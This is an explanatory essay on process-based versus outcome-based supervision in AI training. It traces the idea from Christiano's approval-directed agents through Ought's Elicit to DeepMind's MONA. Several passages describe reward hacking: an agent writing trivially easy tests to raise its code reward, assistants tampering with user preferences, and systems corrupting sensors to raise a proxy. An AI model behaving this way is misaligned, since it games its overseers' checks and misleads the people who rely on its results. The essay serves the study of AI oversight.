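# Process-based and outcome-based supervision: what the distinction means and what lies between

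## What does it mean to supervise a process rather than a result?

Process-based supervision and outcome-based supervision are two ways of giving an AI system feedback during training. Outcome-based supervision gives feedback on the final result, whatever steps led to it, while process-based supervision gives feedback on the steps themselves. A teacher who marks only the final answer to a maths problem is supervising the outcome, and one who marks each line of working is supervising the process. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) draws much the same distinction between rewarding each correct step of reasoning and rewarding only the correct final answer.

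Some researchers use "process-based" and "outcome-based" to describe how a system is built, and others use them to describe how often it is graded, so a method can be process-based in one sense and outcome-based in the other.

### Training, rewards and steps

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the network to predict very large amounts of existing text, then train it further for the work they want it to do. Lambert's (2025) textbook on this later stage, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into imitation of good answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and training on tasks where a program can check the answer.

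In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a problem with a worked solution, and training makes the language model more likely to write that solution. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts. Each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training makes the choices behind high-reward attempts more likely and those behind low-reward attempts less likely. The language model is the policy, meaning the rule that picks what to do next given everything so far.

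A step is the unit that somebody judges. It may be a line of reasoning, a subtask or an action such as running a command, and the designer chooses its size. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps from the problem to the final result. When a language model writes out its reasoning before or with its answer, the written steps are called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of a trace as one action, so a five-line solution is a trajectory of five steps.

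Rewards can come from a person, a program or another network. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek about its reasoning models, describes programmatic rewards for the version called R1-Zero. Rules checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning between designated markers. The two checks carried equal weight, and neither scored the quality of the reasoning.

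The alternative is a reward model, a network that learns from labelled examples to score outputs. Developers use its scores as rewards, or to pick the best of many attempts. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that say whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps. DeepSeek's researchers used neither for reasoning tasks because they had found such models prone to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want if they understood it.

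### The baker's rolls

A baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 15. How many remain? The answer is 9. Suppose a language model writes three solutions and two judges grade them. The outcome judge compares the last number in each solution with 9, and the step judge checks each line.

| | First step | Second step | Outcome judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 4×6=24 | 24−15=9 | right | right, right |
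| Solution B | 4×6=26 | 26−15=9 | right | wrong, wrong |
| Solution C | 4×6=24 | 24−15=8 | wrong | right, wrong |

The outcome judge gives A and B the same score. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, both get it, and rewarding B makes the model a little more likely to write that 4×6 is 26. Solution C gets nothing, so training doesn't favor its correct multiplication over its wrong subtraction. The step judge distinguishes all three solutions and also locates the mistake in C. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) count this as a clear advantage of process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, since a reward model trained only on final answers has to infer where a bad solution went wrong.

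Solutions like B occur in practice. Uesato and colleagues print one from a model they trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. In the problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to find how many masks he uses every 2 days. It correctly calculated 6 masks a day, but then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a day contains 2 days. It multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12. The researchers chose this example because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often such solutions occur.

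Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They trained small language models on 40 kinds of task with a reward for the final answer, then cut each reasoning trace short at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If the answer is as likely after a few words as after the whole trace, the model is hardly using the trace. On 19 of the 40 tasks, reliance on the trace fell over the course of training. They also gave the trace, with the answer removed, to a second model and checked whether it reached the same answer with and without the question. That measure fell on 17 tasks. Accuracy could still rise, because the model could learn many of these tasks without written reasoning. Where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, however, both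 measures reliably rose too. Rewarding the answer may therefore improve the written steps, but does not guarantee it.

Judging steps also requires a rule. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Suppose the writer of Solution B had subtracted correctly and written 26−15=11. The second line would then be correct arithmetic using a wrong number. It would still count as incorrect under this rule, because the label records whether the steps *so far* are correct. A judge who assessed each line separately would mark it correct.

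### A question without an answer key

Both judges can assess the baker easily because the right answer is known. It is harder to judge advice on whether a country should raise its pension age, because the effects on health, work and public debt will take forty years to appear. An outcome judge who wants the real result has to wait that long, and even then won't see what would have happened under the other choice. The judge could use an earlier measure, such as next year's budget figures, but that is a different quantity, and a system could learn to improve it at the expense of the other effects. A step judge can start today by checking whether the adviser looked at comparable countries and whether the projections follow from the stated assumptions. But nobody can yet confirm that steps that look sensible lead to good policy.

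Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, focused on tasks of this sort in its 2022 post *Supervise process, not outcomes*. Its examples include policy decisions and the long-term consequences of vaccines. The post also describes two ways to train a business adviser: optimizing for decisions that look good in hindsight, judged by returns, or imitating decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known.

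The pension case also shows that "outcome" can mean either the last thing a system produces or what happens in the world afterwards. Suppose an official marks only the adviser's final recommendation. This sounds outcome-based, because the official judges the end product and none of the steps. Yet the mark depends on how sensible the advice looks before the policy is tried, not on what the policy does, and the process-based business adviser learns from the same kind of judgement. The two meanings coincide in the baker's problem, and most of the experiments on process supervision have used problems like it.

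### Two founding definitions

The current terms for this distinction come from two 2022 texts. Ought's post defines process-based systems by their "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". A task decomposition splits a task into subtasks that a person can understand and check separately. Outcome-based systems rely on "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final results". End-to-end optimization tunes all the parts of a system together to improve one overall score. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind define outcome-based approaches as supervising the final result, and process-based approaches as supervising "each step of the reasoning process, including the last step", which gives the answer.

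| | Ought | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the terms describe | a system, including how its designers divided the work | the feedback that a model gets in training |
| Process-based | understandable subtasks, plus direct supervision of steps | supervision of every reasoning step |
| Outcome-based | end-to-end optimization on final results | supervision of the final result |
| A typical step | deciding whether a medical study was a randomized trial | one line of a written solution |

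These definitions differ. Suppose one network writes both lines of Solution A and a person marks each line. This fully meets Uesato and colleagues' definition of process-based supervision, but only half of Ought's, because nothing makes the network treat the multiplication and the subtraction as separate tasks. A system that followed Ought's definition would have one component that works out how many rolls the baker made and another that subtracts the sales, each trained on examples or feedback for its own task.

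Having separate components is not enough to make a system process-based for Ought either. Its post discusses MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level using three networks, one of which looks like a model of the game world. Ought still classes MuZero as outcome-based, because training tunes the networks jointly to maximize reward and none of them has to mean anything on its own.

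Uesato and colleagues cite Ought's post as an earlier use of the framing. They distinguish a written trace from a real division of labour, cautioning that written steps do not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, except in strictly modular systems. Their definition is broader than Ought's in one respect. They studied lines of arithmetic, but a footnote extends the distinction to any sequence of actions, which a trainer can supervise by its outcome or one action at a time.

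Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used the terms even more narrowly. In their paper, outcome and process supervision refer only to the labels that train the reward model. They did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. They fine-tuned it on solutions with the right final answer, to teach it to write line by line, and then used the reward model to pick the best of its attempts. OpenAI's announcement of the work described process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. Such a reward model could be used for that, but the experiments did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

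Later machine-learning papers mostly keep the part of the distinction about how often feedback is given. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a move from models that judge only final answers to models that judge steps. *VeriGate* (2026), which combines the two kinds of reward in training, introduces them as feedback that differs "in granularity". Neither description includes Ought's requirement of an understandable decomposition.

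### Four questions to ask of a training signal

No standard taxonomy covers all these uses. Four questions help to sort them and compare sources: how much of the trajectory a mark covers, what is being judged, what the judgement is based on, and how far later rewards are credited back to earlier steps. Other groupings are possible.

Granularity is how much of the trajectory one reward covers. The baker's solution could get one mark overall, one per line or one per token. *VeriGate* writes an outcome reward as R(x, y), one number for the problem x and the complete response y, and a process reward as a number for the next step given the problem and the previous steps. But scoring smaller pieces does not always give more detailed information. Lambert describes ORMs that score every token, whose training labels are all copied from the verdict on the final answer. If such an ORM trained on Solution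 B, its label for every token of 4×6=26 would be "correct".

A supervisor may judge a subtask, a piece of written text or an action. Someone who approves both lines of Solution A has approved some text, which may or may not reflect how the network got to 9. Even Ought's definition can be read in different ways on this point. In *Thoughts on process based supervision*, Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that works on cheaper lidar for cars while people audit random printouts of its work and train it on how much they like them. They are judging a record of the work, whether or not the work came in separable parts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training agents, defines a step as ending with a reward or with a response from the environment that the policy could take into account. By that definition, the baker's two lines are a single step if the only mark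 comes at the end.

The basis of a judgement is the standard used to score a step, and two judges can score the same line on different bases. The line 4×6=26 in Solution B is bad if judged by correctness but good if judged by later success, at least on this attempt, because the right answer followed. An overseer might instead endorse a step, which means approving it as a sensible thing to do before its results are known. For example, the overseer could approve the decision to multiply trays by rolls before anyone had done the calculation.

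Outside mathematics, there is often no way to determine whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so trainers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. The resulting labels score individual actions but are based on outcomes. Lambert would still call a model trained on them a process reward model (PRM), provided that its training uses a label for each step.

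The optimization horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count when training reinforces a step. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards of successive steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. Let the step judge give 1 for a right line and 0 for a wrong one. With γ=1, the line 4×6=24 earns a credit of 2 in Solution A, where a right line follows it, and 1 in Solution C, where a wrong one does. With γ=0 it earns 1 in both. Farquhar and colleagues call the second arrangement myopic optimization, since each step then learns only from its own reward.

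Grading every step therefore does not determine how far ahead an agent learns to optimize for reward. In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, with a separate reward for each stage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, because they raised the reward for its code.

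## Where did the distinction come from?

The terms "process-based" and "outcome-based", which Ought and DeepMind used in work published in 2022, have two sources. One is a 2014 proposal for making AI systems safer by having a person approve their actions. The other is the machine-learning practice of labelling the intermediate steps of a task so that a system learns it faster. Both give feedback on steps, but for different reasons, which became harder to tell apart once the two approaches shared a name.

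### Approving actions instead of pursuing goals

In December 2014 Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed an alternative to goal-directed agents. His essay, which appears on the website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes an AI agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour. A goal-directed agent would instead pick the action it expected to bring about a certain result, even if Hugh could not see why it would work.

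The rule can limit how well a program performs. A goal-directed chess program should play moves that are actually good, while an approval-directed one plays moves that Hugh would think are good. Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits what Arthur can do. Christiano's answer was that Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say if he had a very long time to think, powerful computers, many assistants and "the benefit of hindsight", while the real Hugh does something else. Hugh could also rate much smaller decisions. In chess, he could judge each choice about which line of play to examine next, rather than the final move. A program that made billions of these choices, each with careful thought behind it, could be much smarter than Hugh.

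Christiano favored approving actions rather than outcomes because an overseer who judged outcomes directly would, at least in principle, need to be able to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Approving actions can begin with a simple agent and an ordinary overseer, and both can improve together. He also expected mistakes to do less harm under this approach. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals carelessly, Arthur does its work half-heartedly, and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the error from him.

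In the version closest to machine learning, Hugh occasionally rates a particular action at a particular time, and Arthur learns to predict these ratings. At each moment, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Christiano expected such an agent not to try to manipulate Hugh's judgements, since it does not take future ratings into account when choosing an action. This is an early form of what Farquhar and colleagues call myopic optimization.

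Approval still depends on consequences, because Hugh should rate an action higher if he expects it to turn out better. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could prevent this by rating actions on what Arthur knew beforehand, and approving of the crossing only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. He could also make the ratings reflect the stakes. For example, with 1 for a safe crossing, −1,000 for a collapse and 0.5 for waiting, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so Arthur waits.

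Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goals reappearing inside it. Arthur has to decide which calculations to run to predict Hugh's ratings. If it runs them because they help it predict well, then predicting well is a goal, and the agent is approval-directed only on the surface. Christiano proposed applying the same rule to these internal decisions, so that Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. This would also keep Arthur from searching for actions that Hugh would misunderstand and wrongly rate highly, since Hugh would not approve of the search. An agent that simply maximized Hugh's rating might find such actions.

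This could lead to a regress, because working out what Hugh approves of takes calculations of its own. Christiano replied that all programs, including goal-directed ones, just follow instructions at the lowest level. Designers choose instructions and rules of thumb that tend to lead to approved behaviour, and the program follows them without consulting Hugh about each one. This reply is most convincing for systems whose designers can see and choose the internal steps, which is hard with a neural network. Christiano at first doubted that anyone could find approval-directed agents by searching among black boxes, meaning systems whose inner workings nobody understands, but he later withdrew that conclusion.

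The researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in 2020. Filan, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, recounts it with the example of an AI that writes a book. Someone who rates the first paragraph has to imagine the rest. They may not notice that the book is turning into propaganda for AI, or may approve because they expect the book to sell. The paragraph is then approved as part of a bad long-term plan, even though nobody has rewarded the finished book. Approval of actions therefore depends on predicted results instead of observed ones, and an agent could learn to exploit errors in those predictions.

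### Building a judgement out of small questions

An approval-directed agent needs a capable overseer, and some tasks are too complicated for any person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for such tasks. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where data on long-term results would take ten years to arrive.

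In iterated amplification, a human expert H works with several copies of an AI agent X. H splits a question into subquestions, the copies of X answer them, and H combines their answers. This team should do better than X alone. X then learns to predict the team's answers directly, which makes it a better assistant, and the process repeats. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. Once X has learned to answer those, it can help H with slightly harder ones. To save H's time, the researchers also train another model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.

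One of their test problems shows how this builds up. A fixed rule maps each of 64 numbers to one of the same 64, and X must find where a number ends up after many applications of the rule. Say the question is where 5 ends up after 8 applications. H asks where 5 is after 4 applications, and X answers 17. H then asks where 17 is after 4 more, and X answers 30, which is also the answer to the original question. H only needed to know how to halve the problem. X now learns to get from 5 to 30 directly, and H can use X's new ability to answer questions about 16 applications.

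The method relies on judgements of small steps because it has no other source of feedback. AlphaZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi, was trained in a similar way but also got feedback from who won each game. Nobody can check a transit plan that way, so the only standard for a good answer is how H divides the question and weighs the replies. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can split any piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces unaided. For example, nobody can judge every detail of a large computer network's security, but a person can decide whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

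On five algorithmic puzzles, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. Each puzzle took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, whereas ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. But a short program acted as H, rather than a person, so Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can divide real problems in this way.

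After training, X answers questions without the subquestions. It learns from pairs of questions and final answers, and may solve a problem quite differently from the team that taught it. Christiano and colleagues thought this flexibility was important because solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. Human judgement of small steps produces the answers that X learns from, but nobody judges X's own steps. Ought's later definition, by contrast, required a system that people could understand piece by piece.

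### Labelling steps to learn faster

Other researchers labelled steps because a system that learns only from final answers gets little information from each attempt, a reason unrelated to approval or safety. A task with ten steps and two options at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of choices. If only one sequence gives the right answer, a learner told only whether its final answer is right may need hundreds of attempts before its first success. If somebody marks each choice as right or wrong, the learner can correct all its mistakes after one attempt.

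Machine-learning researchers often call training with labels on intermediate steps strong supervision, and training with labels on final answers alone weak supervision, though both terms have other uses. If the question is where a novel's author was born, a weak label gives only the country, while strong labels might also name the author and mark the sentence that mentions the birthplace. These extra labels take work to produce. In a 2022 study of maths problems, Uesato and colleagues used one to four tokens of labels per question when they supervised only the final answer, and hundreds when they supplied a worked solution.

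The same paper explains why strong supervision need not be process-based. Someone who scores an intermediate step may be judging the step itself or only reporting how things turned out. For example, two coaches might each mark every move in a chess game. One marks the twentieth move as bad because it leaves a rook undefended. The other looks up who won, then marks all the winner's moves as good and all the loser's as bad. Both provide strong supervision because they label every move, but the second coach's labels reflect only the result. A student couldn't tell this from the labels alone and would have to ask how each coach chose them.

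Under Christiano's proposal, supervision could also use very few labels without depending on results. Hugh could give one rating to a whole action without looking at any of the reasoning behind it, and he would not have to wait for the result.

### How the two lines met

Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind, built on Christiano's proposal before working on the experiments on mathematics. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied the ideas in the 2014 essay to tampering, in which an agent interferes with the source of its own feedback. For example, a digital assistant might shift its user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Their agents learned from approval of individual actions, collected in a way that kept an action from corrupting its own rating. Because the approval already reflected long-term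 consequences, the researchers could train agents to maximize only immediate approval (myopic optimization, with γ=0).

TAMER, a 2008 method that the 2020 paper cites, had already used human approval as a training signal. The paper took from Christiano the idea of asking about an action that the agent might not take. It kept the safety purpose but dropped Hugh's long hypothetical deliberation. Its theory assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to give accurate approval, and its experiments used artificial approval scores.

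Ought's post followed in April 2022. Ought wrote that it contained "almost no new ideas" and that credit for any new ones went mainly to Christiano and Uesato, who had both discussed the subject with Ought. The post kept Christiano's preference for judging decisions in foresight and his interest in problems whose results come too late to learn from. But it described how people should build a system, rather than how an agent chooses its actions, as Christiano had. Ought also made splitting a task into understandable parts, which amplification used to produce training answers, part of the definition.

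Later in 2022, Uesato and his colleagues took up Ought's framing in their maths study, which was, as far as they knew, the first empirical paper to discuss it. They described the 2020 method as a "particularly pure version" of process-based feedback. They still made the argument about tampering. If users rate each action separately, an assistant gains nothing by changing their preferences, because the higher ratings they give later do not count towards the action that changed them. Such tampering could not arise in their experiments, because a model that solves school maths problems only writes lines of reasoning and has no user to influence.

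Process-based supervision had thus shifted from approving actions in the world, based on whether they were wise, to labelling lines of arithmetic, based on whether they were correct. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their test was limited. Wrong steps in maths usually make it harder to reach the right answer, so training on outcomes also encourages correct reasoning. In other areas, bad behaviour such as manipulation can improve the measured result, so they expected process and outcome feedback to diverge more there.

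OpenAI's 2023 work built on this study and produced a much larger dataset of 800,000 human labels on steps. At this point the aim of better learning largely displaced the original safety argument. Christiano had wanted overseers to approve actions so that they would not have to evaluate outcomes beyond their understanding. OpenAI presented process supervision as a way to detect logical mistakes, and reported that it performed better "even when judged by outcomes". Its evidence was that judging steps led to more correct answers, which an outcome judge could also have checked. The company still connected the work to safety, and said that reducing logical mistakes was critical for building aligned AGI, meaning highly capable AI that acts as people intend.

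### The attempt to separate them again

Christiano's idea also spread through Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who described "process-based supervision" in an August 2022 essay on how developers might make very powerful AI safe. Karnofsky cited Ought but had got the idea mainly from Christiano. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, Steven Byrnes recounts that he misunderstood what Karnofsky meant and that it took a 7,000-word exchange of comments to sort it out.

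Byrnes had complained that the term was "almost a shell game". Suppose an AI computes for a while, prints a plan, computes again and prints a result. Each printout is the outcome of hidden computation that nobody has supervised, even though the printouts together look like a process. He assumed that the proposal must somehow limit the hidden computation, but Karnofsky's version does not. The AI may spend five hours on calculations that nobody can follow, as long as it has no contact with the internet or with people during that time. It then proposes a step, such as sending an email. People audit some of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and use each audit to train the AI only on what it did since its previous step.

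Training therefore never rewards the AI for what its emails achieve. This is meant to prevent an AI from gaining a little money or influence unnoticed, doing better at its task as a result, and so gradually learning to seek more. Byrnes accepted that it would probably prevent this. His main doubt was whether an AI trained this way could accomplish anything significant.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues named this version of the idea MONA, which combines one-step optimization with an overseer's forward-looking approval. Byrnes asked whether it was the idea he had written about, and Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind authors, confirmed that it was. Shah was fairly sure he had got it from Christiano or Christiano's blog posts, and also from Uesato, who had probably got it from Christiano. The other authors had learned of it from Shah, Uesato or both. As far as Shah knew, Christiano's closest public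 account of it was his work on approval-directed agents.

Shah wrote that one of his aims was to distinguish the idea clearly from other things called "process supervision". In the main experiments, his team gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning identical feedback and varied only the optimization horizon, so the feedback could not explain any difference in behaviour. Byrnes added "MONA" to the title of his own post that September.

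MONA is stricter than the 2014 proposal about hindsight. Christiano allowed Hugh to use it, at least hypothetically, whereas Farquhar and colleagues require approval to be based on how good an action seems for the future, without checking what actually happened. They also rule out step scores worked out backwards from the outcome, like those of the chess coach who looked up the winner.

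## What did Ought mean by a process-based system, and what did Elicit test?

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote a post for Ought explaining why it was devoted to process-based systems and why such systems should work. They were already building one called Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions from scientific papers in a series of separate steps. Elicit's later history shows how much of the plan remained in a commercial product.

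### Trusting a result because of the plan

Ought places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. MuZero, a game-playing program, is at the outcome-based end even though its parts seem to have separate jobs. One network turns a board position into an internal state, a second predicts how a move changes that state, and a third estimates how good the state is and suggests the next move. The internal states need not match anything a chess player would recognize, so we can't assume that the second network has learned the rules of chess.

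At the process-based end, designers choose each part because they have reasons to think it is right for the job. Ought compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, since they could not launch a hundred telescopes and keep the best design. Similarly, archaeologists have no record of when the oldest stone tools were made. They estimate the age of the surrounding sediment from its minerals, which preserve the polarity of the Earth's magnetic field at the time the sediment was laid down.

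Engineers test modules before a launch, so their trust in the plan depends partly on how the parts have performed. Ought's definition allows this. Designers of a process-based system may improve a component based on how well it does its own job, but they avoid adjusting it merely to improve the whole system's result.

Most important tasks are too long to judge in one piece. Ought considers the fundamental problem to be breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, an approach it calls factored cognition. People can then demonstrate each short task or grade attempts at it. A designer can split the task in advance, or the system can split it as it goes, because people can also demonstrate and grade how to split a task.

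Suppose a woman wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She first specifies the kind of iron and the benefits she means, then searches for papers. She checks whether each one studied people like her, whether it was a randomized trial (one that assigns people to treatments by chance) or an analysis of several such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. She discards the papers that fail and combines the rest into an answer. If none are left, she broadens the question and searches again. Ought admitted that this was far from a great process, but a second reader could check any of her decisions long before anyone knew whether the supplements had helped her.

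### Three tasks, each done three ways

Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two ends, and described three versions of each of three tasks.

| Task | Outcome-based | In between | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Tune a neural network so that users rate its results highly | Use the process-based design, but let user ratings set the weight of each consideration | Write down how an ideal judge would assess a result, such as by asking whether its author is an expert, and train a network on each question |
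| Question answering | Train one network to turn questions into answers | Keep separate steps, but learn whichever searches lead to highly rated answers | Train separate networks to write searches, pick out extracts and summarize them, each on human examples or feedback |
| Business adviser | Train on business returns | Imitate human decisions, and use predicted long-term results to choose between options that look equally good | Imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand |

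The middle versions differ greatly in how much outcomes control. In the search engine, user ratings can only change the balance between considerations that people chose. In the business adviser, predicted results only break ties between options that already look sensible. In question answering, ratings of the final answer determine a whole step. Training could produce any way of searching that pleases the raters, including looking for sources that agree with them.

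On its website, Ought identified this middle version of question answering as WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered long questions by browsing the web in text form. This is only partly right, because Ought presented the middle version as an alternative to imitating human searches, and WebGPT was trained partly by imitation. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterated Decomposition*, a later Ought paper, that WebGPT's developers tried imitation, reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, which means generating several attempts and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. Imitation combined with rejection sampling worked best. WebGPT was therefore still between process-based and outcome-based systems, since it learned to browse from people and a reward model selected its answers. Reppert and colleagues also list it among earlier work on process supervision.

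A system's place on the spectrum can also depend on how closely one looks. Ought mentions Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a clear role but trained on outcomes. The collection looks process-based because a person can see what every service is for, but nobody may know how an individual service does its work. Ought concedes that all neural networks are also outcome-based when examined closely, because training sets the weights in every layer to whatever makes the whole network perform well.

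### Two arguments for supervising the process

Ought's first argument was that outcome-based training works best where results arrive quickly. Its examples were keeping people engaged with videos, persuading them in short conversations and designing toxic molecules. Results come slowly or never for forecasts over decades, government policy and research on making AI safe. Ought worried that AI would get much better at the first group of tasks than the second, just when people needed help with the second to manage the consequences. If designers could break a thirty-year forecast into short tasks, they could collect feedback on each one.

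The argument holds only if doing the short tasks well produces a good forecast. A person can confirm that an adviser found the relevant studies and read them correctly, but if everybody has overlooked an important consideration, no step will cover it. Process supervision can therefore apply what people know about reasoning to tasks without feedback, but it is less useful for supplying knowledge that people lack.

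The second argument is about reward hacking. Nobody can write down a goal such as avoiding all side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so designers use a proxy, which cannot fully separate what is good from what only seems good. As systems become more capable, they will find ways to raise the proxy by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier than doing the work. If designers instead understand each component and have reasons to expect it to do its job, the system has no overall score to optimize.

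This protects against gaming the final measure, but each component still learns from feedback. A network that summarizes papers could learn to write summaries that merely look accurate to its graders. Ought's answer was that small components can do less harm. It thought the most serious failures would come from models that could hide knowledge as extensive as whole new branches of science, which a component with little computation and memory is less able to do. Ought thought process-based systems would help even if some outcome-based training remained.

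### Which kind of system displaces the other?

Ought described both kinds of system as attractors, meaning that developers who adopt one find it hard to leave. Developers of an outcome-based system start with components that have clear roles, measure the overall result, and adjust everything to improve it. The result nearly always gets better on that measure, but a component that once found relevant studies may now find whichever studies make the next component's output score well, so that its old description no longer fits.

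A process-based system would need a defense against this. Ought imagined one component proposing a change and explaining why, for example that adjusting some weights improves results. Another component would reject the proposal if it left some part of the system without a clear role. Ought conceded that this pull is much weaker than the other, since it works only within a single system and assumes a fairly sharp line between clear and unclear roles.

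Ought also conceded that end-to-end training had usually outperformed structured systems. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, but developers later replaced them with networks trained end to end, and nobody knew how to make the structured versions competitive on standard tests. Researchers call this the bitter lesson. Ought noted that most software in 2022 was still process-based because it used little machine learning, but DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps. Ought wanted most systems to be largely process-based, with a small amount of outcome-based training, by the time AI transformed the economy.

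Readers of the LessWrong post were most doubtful about the self-defending system. One asked why its maintainers would add such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to tune everything for results. This commenter thought cost was a more likely reason for systems to keep separate parts. A company making a robotic arm could buy a general vision network and a general movement network, sharing the training cost with many other buyers. Another commenter suggested that maintainers might want the rule because a system tuned to one measure may misbehave when conditions change. That explains why they would want a reliable system, but not why separate steps would make it more reliable.

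Another objection was that nobody knows the right process for most tasks, and that fixing one might prevent a model from finding a better one. Finally, the commenter questioned whether separate parts make a system easier to understand. A system optimized for a known outcome in a known environment may behave more predictably than an equally capable program with thousands of handwritten lines, and developers can search automatically for inputs that make a trained network fail. The commenter therefore thought limited human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better. Nobody replied to this last objection, although it is a serious one for Ought, because someone can understand every part of a large program without understanding how the parts interact.

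### How Elicit divided up a literature review

Ought began building Elicit after finishing another set of experiments at the end of 2019, originally to help forecasters estimate probabilities and keep track of their beliefs. By 2022 Ought had shifted Elicit to literature review, a task where it expected only a good process to produce correct answers.

Researchers who review medical evidence often work roughly as the woman with the iron supplements did. They find trials that might be relevant, judge whether each one addresses their question and how far they can trust it, then combine the results according to quality. Reppert and colleagues worked on two parts of this process: establishing whether a trial used a placebo, and establishing which groups took part and how many people in each kept to the treatment. Placebo use matters because trials with a convincing placebo usually provide stronger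 evidence.

Their definition of process supervision kept Ought's understandable task decompositions and allowed for either imitating human steps or rewarding steps that people endorse. In their own experiments, however, a developer supervised by checking the output of each step and then changing the program, and did not use these judgements to train the language model. Elicit was therefore a process-based system in Ought's sense that involved almost no process-based training. The definition that Uesato and colleagues had published two months earlier would not cover it, because that definition concerns the feedback a model gets in training.

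The method, iterated decomposition, starts with the simplest program that could do the task, such as one that finds a relevant paragraph and answers from it. The developer runs it on papers for which the right answers are known, looks for mistakes, and traces each one to a step. A wrong answer might come from choosing the wrong paragraph or from misreading the right one, and the developer improves whichever step failed. They may split that step into smaller ones, reword its instructions or give it examples, and then run the whole program again. Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool that displayed the input and output of every step, even in programs that called a language model thousands of times.

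| Task | Answers tested | Original method | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups took part? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

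### What produced the improvements?

In Elicit's original method, a small ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph, and OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002 answered from it. This gave 14 wrong answers out of 48 on the placebo question. Reppert and colleagues found that all 14 trials did use a placebo, and that the ranking model had missed the passage that stated this most clearly each time.

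They replaced the method with two procedures based on how they read papers themselves. The first listed the groups in the trial, checked whether any looked like a placebo group, and then checked whether participants could tell which group they were in. The second checked whether each paragraph of the paper showed that there was a placebo. A fixed rule combined the two results, and the new program made only one mistake.

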